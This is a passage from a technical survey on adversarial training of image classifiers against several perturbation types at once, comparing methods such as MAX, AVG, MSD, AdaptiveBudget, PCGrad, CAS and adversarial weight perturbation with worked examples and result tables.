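Theorems 4 and 5 cover linear models trained by gradient steps. They assume that the loss L_i under each source is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The loss must also be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most M times the distance the parameters move. The learning rate η must be below 2/M, and the sources' gradients must be linearly independent except at an optimum. Theorem 4 states that if one player dominates throughout, every player's loss increases. Theorem 5 states that AVG lowers the overall loss.

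Theorem 4 is false as stated. One counterexample is a dominating player with loss w²/2, for which M = 1, and a learning rate η of 0.5. One step from w = 1 leads to w = 0.5, and the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The published proof reverses a sign in the strong convexity inequality. With the correct sign, the assumptions imply that the dominating player's loss falls by at least η(1 − Mη/2)‖g_i‖², where g_i is that player's gradient.

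A step on one source can still raise the losses of the others. To first order, a step on source i changes the loss of source j by −η(g_i · g_j), so source j's loss rises if the two gradients point in opposing directions. The proof omits this term, but that is valid only when the gradients are perpendicular.

Theorem 5 holds because the average of smooth losses is smooth, so a small enough gradient step lowers it. The same argument applies to a single dominating loss, so the two theorems give no reason to expect AVG to converge where a dominated run would not.

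### Several sources or exact alternation?

When ℓ∞ dominates completely, MAX is the same as ordinary ℓ∞ training. If the cycle in Theorem 3 came from having several sources, it would not occur when training against ℓ∞ alone.

It persists in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022), which studied a linear classifier with almost the same data and only an ℓ∞ attacker. Training alternated between finding the exact worst perturbation for the current weights and the exact best weights for that perturbation. A feature whose mean is smaller than the attacker's budget never kept a weight of the same sign from one round to the next. The paper proves that training does not converge when the budget exceeds 2μ and there are enough weak features and enough regularisation (a penalty on large weights).

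They then put the formula for the worst perturbation directly into the objective:

min_w E[ max(0, 1 − y(w · x) + ε‖w‖₁) ] + (λ/2)‖w‖₂²

The damage now depends on the new weights, so changing their signs no longer avoids it. Every solution gives zero weight to the features that the attacker can reverse. In a simulation with a strong feature that was right 70% of the time, the resulting classifier had 70% accuracy with and without attacks. Alternating training produced 100% accuracy on unaltered data but 0% under attack.

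In practice, this effect depends on the number of gradient steps between attacks. Balcan and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST at an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255, with five gradient steps after each new attack. After ten rounds, alternating training had about 20% robust accuracy and the direct objective about 80%. With only one gradient step per attack, the two performed similarly. The robust accuracy of alternating training was about 10 points lower with two steps than with one, and almost 20 points lower with three.

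The one-step result follows from Danskin's theorem, though Balcan and colleagues found it surprising. The gradient at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, so the two methods take the same first step. They differ only when the model keeps training on an outdated attack. Standard adversarial training computes a new attack for every update, as do MAX and MSD, so the cycle arises mainly from exact alternation with a large budget.

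The simulations by Wang, Zhang and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. With 1,000 input features and all three budgets at 2μ, nearly every weight changed sign at each epoch under MAX, while none did under AVG. The ℓ∞ attack reverses the mean of the weak features to −μ, but the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks leave it close to μ, so the mean across AVG's three copies of the data is about μ/3, still positive. AVG was probably stable because the two weak attacks offset the strong one, and a much larger ℓ∞ budget might have made AVG's weights change sign too.

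They also tried to make ℓ1 dominate by doubling its budget to 4μ, and saw exactly the same curves. But with equal weights, the ℓ∞ attack still lowered the margin 500 times as much as the ℓ1 attack. ℓ∞ also still dominated when they doubled the ℓ2 budget. These runs repeat the ℓ∞ case, so they provide no evidence about domination by other norms.

### The neglected source on MNIST

In neural networks, ℓ∞ was often the neglected source, although the theory predicts that it will dominate. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a four-layer network on MNIST with the budgets and settings that Maini and colleagues chose for MSD. The table gives percentage accuracy under PGD, before any adjustment of the budgets during training.

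| Trained with | Unaltered | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 only | 99.1 | 67.8 | 66.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ℓ∞ only | 99.2 | 54.6 | 61.8 | 88.9 | 52.1 |
| MAX | 98.6 | 67.1 | 67.2 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
| MSD | 98.2 | 67.3 | 68.0 | 62.4 | 59.7 |
| AVG | 99.1 | 70.6 | 69.4 | 59.5 | 55.4 |

The MAX model is much closer to the ℓ2-trained model than to the ℓ∞-trained one. The linear formula suggests it should be closer to the ℓ∞-trained model, because at the MNIST budgets of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1, ℓ∞ is the worst attack for any linear classifier that gives equal weight to at least 45 of the 784 pixels.

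The result is also odd for a procedure that trains on the worst attack. At least 46% of the test images withstood the ℓ2 attack but not the ℓ∞ attack. The ℓ∞ loss is normally higher on such images, so MAX should have kept choosing the ℓ∞ attack for them until the model improved. Either the training search missed damaging ℓ∞ perturbations, or the model trained on them without learning to withstand new ones.

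The result may also be specific to this run. Maini and colleagues' tuned MAX model kept 51.0% accuracy under ℓ∞, even though they tested it with a wider set of attacks. They also reported that nearly all the MNIST models from their search exceeded 50% union accuracy under gradient-based attacks alone, which makes 21.2% an outlier by that standard. They had to give the ℓ1 attack more random restarts during training to get their result, so the balance between sources depended partly on how thorough each attack's search was.

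The ℓ∞-only model's 52.1% union accuracy doesn't show that MAX is worse than ignoring two of the norms, because Maini and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained model fell to 3.7% once they included gradient-free attacks.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues looked for domination directly by recording which attack had the largest gradient at each update. The table shows the longest run of consecutive updates in which each attack had the largest gradient.

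| Method | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 15 | 337 | 52 | 21.2 |
| MSD | 60 | 113 | 6,891 | 59.7 |
| AVG | 8 | 291 | 32 | 55.4 |

MSD had the best union accuracy, but also by far the longest run of consecutive updates in which the same attack had the largest gradient. MAX had the worst accuracy, yet none of its runs lasted more than 337 updates. Long runs are therefore a poor warning sign. They are also based on gradient size, while MAX and MSD choose by loss.

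On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ was again the weakest norm for all three methods. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggested that its budget was too small, so the gradients of the other attacks outweighed its own. Theorem 1 covers the opposite case, where ℓ∞ dominates despite a small budget.

Results on CIFAR-100 suggest that weak training attacks are another cause. The MAX model had almost equal accuracy under ℓ1 and ℓ∞ PGD (25.5% and 25.0%), as expected when training always targets the worst attack. Under AutoAttack, ℓ∞ accuracy was 22.0% but ℓ1 accuracy was only 13.0%. Training had balanced the losses that its attacks found, but the ℓ1 attack underestimated the true loss.

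Wang, Zhang and colleagues used their theory to motivate AdaptiveBudget, a method that changes the budgets during training. AdaptiveBudget can be useful even if domination does not prevent convergence, because a model can converge and still be vulnerable to a neglected source.

### Why one source gets more influence

Wang, Wei and colleagues note that attacks differ in the scale of their losses and in how hard they are to optimise, and that either difference can bias the updates. Loss scale matters most under MAX, which compares losses directly, while gradient size matters most under AVG. With cross-entropy, two attacks can have very different losses but nearly equal gradients. If one attack lowers the probability of the correct class to 0.05, the loss is 3.0, and if another lowers it to 0.0005, the loss is 7.6. The gradient with respect to the correct class's output score has magnitude 0.95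 for the first attack and 0.9995 for the second. MAX would always choose the second attack, while AVG would give the two similar influence at the output layer.

Equal weights do not guarantee that AVG will reduce the loss on every source. Suppose one source has gradient (10, 0) and another has (−1, 1). Their average is (4.5, 0.5), and a small step against it lowers the first loss but raises the second by about 4 times the learning rate. Neither source dominates by the formal definition, since each has a weight of 1/2, but the larger gradient largely determines the update.

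Budgets affect both quantities. In the linear example, halving the ℓ∞ budget to 0.015 raises the number of inputs at which the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks tie from 400 to 800, so the worst attack on a classifier that uses 500 inputs equally would change from ℓ∞ to ℓ1.

Sources also differ in how quickly a model can learn to resist them. Suppose the loss under source A cannot fall below 1.5, while the loss under source B starts at 1.2 and could fall to 0.3. MAX trains only on A, even after the loss under A has stopped falling. This is correct if only the worst loss matters, but the model misses the available improvement on B.

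Part of the difference in learning speed comes from the shape of the loss. Xiao, Qin and colleagues found in *Improving Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations through the Lens of Uniform Stability* that ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks contribute differently to the smoothness of the loss. Where the gradient changes quickly as the parameters change, large steps can overshoot, so a learning rate that suits one attack may be too high for another.

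### A diagnostic routine

A developer can check whether one source dominates by running every attack on a fixed set of held-out images, for example once per epoch. With 500 images, this takes little compute compared with training on tens of thousands.

1. **Measure the share of images on which each source is worst.** Record the size of the lead as well, because a source that is worst by 0.01 on every image is hardly more damaging than the next one. Repeat the measurement with stronger attacks than in training. If the ranking changes, the training attacks are giving MAX the wrong information.
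2. **Compare gradients.** Compute the average parameter gradient g_i for each source, its length, and the angle between each pair. Then take the actual change in the parameters, Δθ, over one update. The product g_i · Δθ estimates how much that update changed the loss of source i, and a positive value means that it made the model more vulnerable. Average over many updates, since single batches are noisy.
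3. **Track the speed of learning.** Wang, Wei and colleagues fit a straight line to the logarithm of each attack's recent losses. On this scale, a fall from 2.0 to 1.0 counts the same as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1, so attacks with different loss scales are comparable.
4. **Compare each source with a specialist.** Subtract the accuracy of a specialist of the same size from the joint model's, using the same strong attacks for both.

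Comparison with a specialist shows whether a source is neglected or just hard. The table makes this comparison for the results of Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in percentage points, using PGD for MNIST and AutoAttack for CIFAR-10.

| Data | Method | Gap under ℓ2 | Gap under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MAX | +0.4 | −67.7 |
| MNIST | MSD | +1.2 | −26.5 |
| MNIST | AVG | +2.6 | −29.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAX | −9.3 | −9.6 |
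| CIFAR-10 | MSD | −1.1 | −4.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | AVG | +2.4 | −11.0 |

On MNIST, all three methods fell further below the specialist under ℓ∞ than under the other attacks, even though MSD's accuracies looked well balanced. On CIFAR-10, the MAX model was 15 points less accurate under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2, but it was about equally far below both specialists. It had lost robustness evenly, and its accuracy was lower under ℓ∞ because that was the harder attack at these budgets. The AVG model did lose robustness unevenly on CIFAR-10, falling below the ℓ∞ specialist while slightly exceeding the ℓ2 specialist.

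The ℓ1 column is missing because the ℓ1 specialists were unusable. The CIFAR-10 specialist is the model described earlier that failed completely under AutoAttack, and the MNIST one had 47.3% accuracy under ℓ1 PGD, about 20 points less than the ℓ2-trained model. A specialist is a useful standard only if the attack used to train it was strong enough.

These measurements suggest a cause, which a short training run from the same checkpoint can test. If robustness to a neglected source recovers when its attack gets more steps or restarts, the search was too weak. If it recovers when the source's gradient is rescaled to the same length as the others, gradient size was the problem. If neither change helps and the gradient keeps opposing the others, the sources may conflict, and the next step is to run the tests for a true conflict described earlier. The same comparisons work for sources outside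 the input, such as errors in a model's weights. Training against weight errors can reduce robustness to input attacks.

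## Keeping the weaker sources in training

When training neglects a source, a developer can change the attack budgets, the weights on the losses, the gradients, parts of the network, or how often each attack appears. Nearly all these corrections rely on losses or gradients from the training attacks, so they can't make up for an attack that is too weak to find damaging perturbations.

### Raising the budget of the hardest attack

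AdaptiveBudget, the method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues based on their domination theorems, sets new budgets for every batch. It first runs each attack at its normal budget and measures the length ‖g‖ of the resulting loss gradient. The attack with the middle gradient keeps its budget, and the other two change in proportion to their gradients:

ε_max ← ε_max · ‖g_max‖ / ‖g_mid‖

ε_min ← ε_min · ‖g_min‖ / ‖g_mid‖

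Suppose the gradient lengths for a batch are 3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 1 for ℓ1, and the normal budgets are 0.03, 0.5 and 12. The budgets for that batch become 0.045, 0.5 and 6. MAX, MSD or AVG then trains on attacks of those sizes. The next batch starts from the normal budgets again.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues enlarge the attack that already has the most influence because they take its large gradient as a sign that the model has not yet learned to resist it. Training on a harder version should teach the model to handle the attack, whose gradient should then shrink until another attack has more influence. Cutting the attack's budget would reduce its influence immediately, but the model would then train on weaker perturbations than it has to withstand.

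The argument fails if the model cannot learn to resist the attack, because the gradient then stays large and the budget stays high. The argument also conflicts with the paper's explanation that ℓ∞ was the weakest norm on CIFAR-10 because the other attacks' gradients outweighed the ℓ∞ gradient. If the ℓ∞ gradient is the smallest, AdaptiveBudget cuts the ℓ∞ budget further.

But accuracy improved. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with gradient lengths measured in the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 norm gave similar results.

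| Method | Unaltered | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 79.6 | 41.4 | 53.7 | 38.4 | 37.6 |
| MAX with AdaptiveBudget | 76.9 | 45.7 | 60.4 | 44.7 | 42.9 |
| MSD | 79.2 | 45.5 | 61.9 | 43.1 | 41.6 |
| MSD with AdaptiveBudget | 77.6 | 46.4 | 62.3 | 45.2 | 43.4 |
| AVG | 83.8 | 49.7 | 65.4 | 37.0 | 36.6 |
| AVG with AdaptiveBudget | 81.6 | 52.7 | 64.6 | 43.1 | 42.5 |

AVG had the clearest gain in accuracy on a neglected source. Its ℓ∞ accuracy was 11 points below the specialist's, and AdaptiveBudget reduced that gap to about 5 points while ℓ2 accuracy fell by less than one point. MAX improved under all three norms, so AdaptiveBudget seems to have improved its training in general. All three methods lost 1.6 to 2.7 points of accuracy on unaltered images.

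On CIFAR-100, AdaptiveBudget raised union accuracy from 12.2% to 20.6% for MAX and from 16.1% to 18.9% for AVG, but only from 21.0% to 21.3% for MSD. This brought MAX roughly level with ordinary MSD. The largest gain was on MNIST, where MAX went from 21.2% to 61.3% under PGD, but the 21.2% baseline is the unusually poor run described earlier.

The method also doubles the attack computations for MAX and AVG, from three per batch to six, because it needs one round of attacks to measure the gradients and another for training.

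### Weighting the losses

MAX gives one attack all the weight, while AVG gives every attack the same weight. Jingkang Wang, Tianyun Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, used a compromise based on Qian and colleagues' work on multiple domains. For K attacks with losses F_1 to F_K, they choose the weights that maximise

Σ w_i F_i − (γ/2) · Σ (w_i − 1/K)²

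where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The first term favours the attack with the highest loss, and the second penalises unequal weights.

Completing the square shows that the best weights are the closest allowed point to the vector with entries 1/K + F_i/γ. Subtracting the same number from every entry and replacing negative results with zero gives this point, provided the number is chosen so that the weights sum to 1. With losses of 2, 1 and 0.5 and γ = 3, the entries are 1, 0.67 and 0.5. Subtracting 0.39 from each gives weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11.

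| γ | Weight on loss 2 | Weight on loss 1 | Weight on loss 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 30 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Towards infinity | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The weights match those of MAX whenever γ is no larger than the gap between the two highest losses (1 in this example). A suitable γ therefore depends on the scale of the losses. If the losses move closer together during training, the same γ gives more equal weights.

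In training, the method updates the weights with small gradient steps while the attacks run, rather than solving for them exactly. This takes about 15% longer than MAX or AVG. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 46.2% union accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.1% for MSD. Most of the gain came from ℓ∞, where accuracy rose from 44.4% to 46.9%, while accuracy for the other two norms changed by half a point or less. On MNIST, union accuracy was 59.3%, compared with 55.9% for MSD.

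The weights also show which attack is currently hardest. Jingkang Wang and colleagues trained on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks with the ℓ∞ budget fixed, and the weight on the ℓ2 attack rose as they increased its budget from 1 to 4. But an attack whose loss has stopped falling keeps its high weight, as it does under MAX.

### Giving each attack its own step size

Attacks also differ in how sharply their losses curve. Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022) observed in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis* that robust accuracy under MAX and MSD fluctuated from epoch to epoch, and studied the smoothness of the losses to find a remedy.

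They illustrated the differences with linear regression. The worst-case loss depends on a norm of the model's weights, and its gradient jumps wherever that norm has a kink:

- Under ℓ2 attacks, the only kink is where all the weights are zero.
- Under ℓ∞ attacks, there is a kink wherever any one weight is zero.
- Under ℓ1 attacks, there is a kink wherever two weights tie for the largest.

An objective that combines the three attacks has kinks in all of these places.

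For non-linear models, let β_p be the fastest rate at which the gradient of attack p's loss can change as the parameters move. The corresponding bound for AVG is the mean of the β_p, while for MAX it is set by the roughest attack. Xiao and colleagues replaced AVG's single learning rate with a separate rate α_p for each of the P attacks:

θ ← θ − (1/P) · Σ α_p ∇R_p(θ), with α_p ≤ 1/β_p

where R_p is the average loss under attack p. If the three values of β_p are 2, 4 and 12, their mean is 6 and the single rate can be at most 1/6. That is twice the limit for the roughest attack (1/12) but only a third of the limit for the smoothest (1/2). Separate rates let each attack use its own limit.

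Xiao and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 against an attacker who picks a norm at random. This goal corresponds to average accuracy rather than union accuracy. Their guarantees assume convex losses, and nobody knows the exact β_p values for a neural network, so training has to estimate them. The rule also doesn't depend on which source is neglected, so a neglected source gets the smallest step if its loss is the most sharply curved.

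### Removing conflicts between gradients

PCGrad, a method that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for training one model on several tasks, changes the directions of the gradients. It compares each source's gradient g_i with every other gradient g_j. If g_i · g_j is negative, the two conflict, and PCGrad removes the part of g_i that points against g_j:

g_i ← g_i − (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) · g_j

The model then takes a step using the edited gradients together.

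In the earlier example, the two gradients are (10, 0) and (−1, 1), and AVG's update raises the second loss. PCGrad changes the first gradient to (5, 5) and the second to (0, 1), so their average becomes (2.5, 3). For a small learning rate η, this update lowers the first loss by about 25η and the second by about 0.5η.

With two sources, a PCGrad step never raises either loss, to first order. With three or more, removing one conflict can create another. PCGrad also does little to correct unequal gradient lengths. In the example, the first loss still falls 50 times as fast as the second. If two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad reduces both to zero and the model does not change.

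Wang, Wei and colleagues applied PCGrad to their 21 attacks. Compared with AVG, it raised weighted average accuracy by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on SVHN. PCGrad took only about 1% longer than AVG, but both methods compute every attack for every batch. This may be practical with three attacks, but with 21 it took over 13 hours on average.

### Keeping old robustness during fine-tuning

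A robust model can lose robustness to one source when a developer fine-tunes it on another. *RAMP* reports that one epoch of fine-tuning on ℓ1 attacks greatly reduced the ℓ∞ robustness of an ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 model. E-AT also lost much of this robustness.

The proposed remedy is to make the model's predictions under the two attacks agree. Each batch goes through these steps:

1. Run both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ1 attack on every image.
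2. Select the images that the model still classifies correctly under the ℓ∞ attack.
3. On those images, measure the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the ℓ∞ predictions to the ℓ1 predictions.
4. Add λ times the average divergence to the ordinary MAX loss over the two attacks.

Suppose the model gives the three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 under the ℓ∞ attack, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 under the ℓ1 attack. If the first class is the correct one, the model classifies the image correctly under the ℓ∞ attack, so the image is included, with a divergence of 0.37. The MAX loss for this image is 1.20, and with λ = 0.5 the total is 1.39. Including only correctly classified images avoids training the model to copy its own mistakes.

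Fine-tuning with this loss gave higher union accuracy than E-AT on every large model tested, by 1.7 to 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 3.1 and 5.7 points on two ImageNet models. The larger ImageNet gain came from ℓ1 accuracy, which rose from 23.8% to 30.0%, while ℓ∞ accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images each fell by 2.4 points.

Much of this advantage over E-AT probably comes from running both attacks on every image, as MAX does. When *RAMP* compared the new loss with MAX at two other sets of budgets, fine-tuned union accuracy differed by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The new loss had larger gains over MAX when training from scratch at those budgets, of 2.7 and 1.5 points. At the usual budgets, the full method scored 44.6% and MAX scored 44.0%, a difference within the variation between runs.

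Leaving out a norm can cause neglect, as one of those other settings shows. With the ℓ2 budget raised from 0.5 to 1.5, E-AT, which leaves out ℓ2, reached 25.5% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks when trained from scratch, compared with 35.7% for MAX.

*RAMP* proposes choosing which two attacks to pair by comparing the volumes of their balls, but at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets this rule does not select the pair that *RAMP* uses. Cubes with the same volumes as the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls would have sides of about 0.063, 0.037 and 0.021, so the two largest balls are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. Comparing accuracies after training on each attack is a more direct way to find the pair that conflicts.

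The full method also protects accuracy on unaltered images, which adversarial training can neglect too. In each epoch, one copy of the model trains on unaltered images and another on attacked ones. The method then compares how each layer's weights changed in the two copies. If the changes point in broadly the same direction, it adds part of the change from unaltered images to the change from attacked ones. Otherwise, it ignores the change from unaltered images. In ordinary ℓ∞ training, this raised accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5% on unaltered images and from 47.4% to 48.3% under attack. The extra training added about 6 seconds to each 78-second epoch.

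### Separate normalisation for each kind of attack

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each internal feature by its mean and spread. Attacks shift these statistics in different ways, so a single set may suit none of the attacks.

Lo and Patel (2020), in *Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos*, gave a video classifier separate normalisation layers for unaltered videos, norm-bounded attacks and physically realisable attacks such as a sticker in the scene. The three branches share the rest of the network, so the extra layers add few parameters. A second, smaller network estimates which kind of input it has received and weights the branches' outputs accordingly.

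They trained on small ℓ∞ noise and on an adversarial rectangle placed over each frame. They also tested two attacks not used in training, one that changes the border of each frame and one that changes 100 scattered pixels per frame. The table shows percentage accuracy on UCF-101, a collection of human action videos. Here union accuracy also requires the unaltered video to be classified correctly.

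| Method | Unaltered | Noise | Rectangle | Border | Pixels | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 68.9 | 38.1 | 51.4 | 18.5 | 49.6 | 17.3 |
| MAX | 72.8 | 32.5 | 31.0 | 5.8 | 49.4 | 5.5 |
| MSD | 70.2 | 43.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 56.0 | 0.7 |
| Separate normalisation | 74.2 | 44.6 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 | 34.8 |
| Separate normalisation, branch chosen by hand | 83.7 | 46.4 | 65.6 | 57.0 | 60.4 | 40.7 |

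MSD almost completely neglected the rectangle attack, even though training included it. Separate normalisation doubled AVG's union accuracy, with most of the benefit on the border attack. The gain in percentage points was much smaller on HMDB-51, a harder video dataset, where union accuracy rose from 1.4% to 5.0%.

The defence depends on its selector choosing the right branch. When Lo and Patel sent rectangle attacks through the branch for norm-bounded attacks, accuracy was 7.7% instead of 65.6%. An attacker could therefore try to fool the selector as well as the classifier. Lo and Patel tested such an attack and found it weaker than attacking the classifier's output alone. But their main tests used only five attack steps, so a stronger search might do more damage.

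The same idea may suit attacks that are more alike. *Towards Defending Multiple ℓp-norm Bounded Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization* (2020) applies it to attacks bounded by different ℓp norms.

### Sampling the attacks that help most

When training uses many attacks, changing how often it uses each one takes the least computation. Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), the bandit method from Wang, Wei and colleagues, runs one attack per batch, like SAT and E-AT. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, balancing those that have worked well against those it has rarely tried.

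CAS adds two rewards for each attack v. The first is the learning speed from the diagnostic routine, measured on v's own losses and multiplied by v's importance weight.

The second reward estimates how training on v affects the other attacks:

Σ_{k≠v} w_k · (n_v,k / n_k) · log( previous L_k / current L_k )

Here L_k is the loss at each of the last two uses of attack k, n_k is the number of updates between them, and n_v,k is how many of those updates used v. Suppose the ℓ∞ loss falls from 2.0 to 1.8 over ten updates, six on fog and four on blur. The logarithm of 2.0/1.8 is 0.105, so with a weight of 1, fog receives 0.063 and blur 0.042. If the loss had risen, both would have been penalized.

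This reward adds little computation because it uses only losses that training already calculates. But it assigns credit by counting updates, so if fog helped and blur did harm, both would still receive a positive reward. The two losses also come from different batches, which adds noise.

CAS combines the total reward R_v with an exploration term:

score_v = exp(αR_v) + √( 2 log N / N_v )

where N_v is the number of times training has used attack v, and N is the total for all attacks. The probability of choosing v is proportional to its score times its importance weight.

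With α = 10 and N = 1,000, an attack with a reward of 0.05 and 100 uses has a score of 1.65 + 0.37 = 2.02. An attack with a reward of −0.05 and 10 uses has a score of 0.61 + 1.18 = 1.78, so CAS chooses it almost as often despite its negative reward. Both terms are always positive, so CAS never excludes an attack.

The table shows weighted average accuracy (%) over the 21 attacks, including results with parts of CAS removed.

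| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 51.41 | 27.53 | 55.91 | 2,387 |
| CAS without the cross-attack reward | 51.42 | 27.54 | 55.77 | not reported |
| CAS without exploration | 51.65 | 27.76 | 57.59 | not reported |
| CAS | 51.79 | 27.99 | 57.76 | 2,408 |
| PCGrad | 52.07 | 28.14 | 57.58 | 47,824 |

CAS performs nearly as well as PCGrad in about a twentieth of the time. Without the cross-attack reward, CAS performs almost exactly like random sampling, so learning speed alone seems to be a poor way to choose an attack. The exploration term adds less than a quarter of a point. On CIFAR-10, CAS's lead over SAT is about as large as the variation between repeated runs of either method, but on SVHN the lead is clearer.

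These results are again averages without union accuracy, so they can hide a neglected source. On CIFAR-10, CAS scored 1.7 points higher than SAT on the semantic attacks but 0.9 points lower on the three norms. Each semantic attack carries 1/36 of the total weight, so an 18-point drop in accuracy on one of them would lower the average by half a point.

CAS can also neglect some sources if it relies too heavily on its rewards. Raising α from 10 to 50 lowered average accuracy on the norms from 52.9% to 50.6%, while semantic accuracy rose slightly. Raising the importance weight of each norm from 1 to 12 had a similar effect, increasing accuracy on the norms by 2.8 points but lowering semantic accuracy by 3.8 points. Both changes are larger than most of the differences between methods.

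Wang, Wei and colleagues also proved that CAS converges if the losses are strongly convex, the learning rate decays and the sampling probabilities stabilize on average. The proof also covers other random sampling rules, including SAT, so it is not a reason to prefer CAS.

### Comparing the gains

The table lists union accuracies under AutoAttack, in percent, for the three of these methods that have results for 18-layer networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 at nearly the same budgets. It also includes the MAX and MSD results that each work used for comparison.

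| Method | MAX baseline | MSD baseline | Best result with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised weights | 30.8 | 44.1 | 46.2 |
| AdaptiveBudget | 37.6 | 41.6 | 43.4 |
| *RAMP* | 44.0 | 43.9 | 44.6 |

The MAX baselines differ by 13 points, far more than any method's lead over its best baseline. AdaptiveBudget improved MAX by 5.3 points, but its best result is still slightly below the ordinary MAX result in the last row, even though that MAX model faced a slightly larger ℓ∞ budget (8/255 instead of 0.03). The AutoAttack versions and other test details also differed, so the three methods cannot be ranked from the table. But the results do suggest that a developer should tune MAX or MSD carefully before adding a correction.

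### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

The diagnostic routine described earlier can narrow the choice.

| Finding | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks change which source is worst | More steps or restarts for the weak attack |
| One source narrowly leads on most images under MAX | Regularised weights, with γ larger than the typical lead |
| The neglected source has the largest gradient | AdaptiveBudget |
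| The neglected source has the smallest gradient | A higher weight for that source |
| Gradients often oppose each other | PCGrad for a few sources, CAS for many |
| Fine-tuning on a new attack removes old robustness | MAX on both attacks, then paired predictions |
| Sources alter the input in very different ways | Separate normalisation |
| Accuracy fluctuates between epochs | A smaller step for the attack with the most sharply curved loss |

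If every source falls short of its specialist by a similar amount, rebalancing is unlikely to help, and more data or a larger network is better to try first. If the leading source's loss has stopped falling, giving it more weight or a larger budget may only take training away from sources that could still improve. The developer can then set a minimum level of robustness for each source, as described earlier, and use the remaining training on the sources that can still improve. None of these methods can resolve a true conflict between two sources.

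Regularised weights, PCGrad and CAS need only a loss or gradient for each source, so they could also include sources that do not change the input, such as errors in a model's weights. Separate normalisation could not, because it depends on identifying the source from the input.

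## Combining input perturbations with label noise, weight errors and distribution shift

Developers can combine adversarial training with defences against weight errors, wrong labels and distribution shift, but these sources of uncertainty affect a model differently. An input perturbation changes one example, a weight error affects every example, and a wrong label is in the data before training starts.

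### Perturbing inputs and weights together

Weight errors can come from attacks as well as from rounding and faulty memory. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations*, mention attackers who flip bits in memory.

Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, perturbed weights for a different reason, which was to reduce overfitting. After 200 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network classified 84% of attacked training images correctly but only 43% of attacked test images. This gap grew as the loss became more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the network to keep its loss low under the worst small change, a method they called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP):

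min_θ max_{v∈V} (1/n) Σ_i max_{‖δ_i‖≤ε} L(f_{θ+v}(x_i + δ_i), y_i)

Each image has its own perturbation δ_i, but all images share the weight perturbation v. In each layer l, the norm of v_l is at most a fraction γ of the norm of that layer's weights, so ‖v_l‖ ≤ γ‖θ_l‖. An absolute limit would make little sense for a ReLU network, because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the outputs unchanged.

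Each update has three steps:

1. Run ten PGD steps on the inputs with the current weights.
2. Take one gradient step on the weights to raise the average loss of the batch, scaled to the weight budget.
3. Compute the loss gradient at θ + v, apply it to θ, and discard v.

The weight perturbation adds about 8% to the training time.

This objective favours solutions around which the loss is flat. Suppose the loss at distance w from one solution is 0.1 + 50w², and at distance w from another it is 0.3 + 0.5w². The first has the lower loss under ordinary training. If v can move the weights by up to 0.1, the worst losses are 0.6 and 0.305, so the second has the lower loss under AWP.

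On CIFAR-10, AWP raised the 18-layer network's best accuracy under PGD from 52.8% to 55.4%, and a wider network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 52.6% to 54.0%. Wu and colleagues attacked only the inputs and left the weights intact, so these gains don't measure robustness to weight errors.

### Why large weight perturbations reduce robustness

*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2022) varied the weight budget from zero to eight times its normal size. Small budgets improved the best robust accuracy, while large ones reduced it significantly. Wu and colleagues had seen the same pattern. Values of γ between 0.001 and 0.005 gave clear gains, but 0.02 lowered robustness on both training and test images.

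Yu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since a network that must resist large weight changes has less left for resisting altered inputs. They think that small weight perturbations help mainly by preventing overfitting, and that robustness to weight changes does not itself improve robustness to altered inputs.

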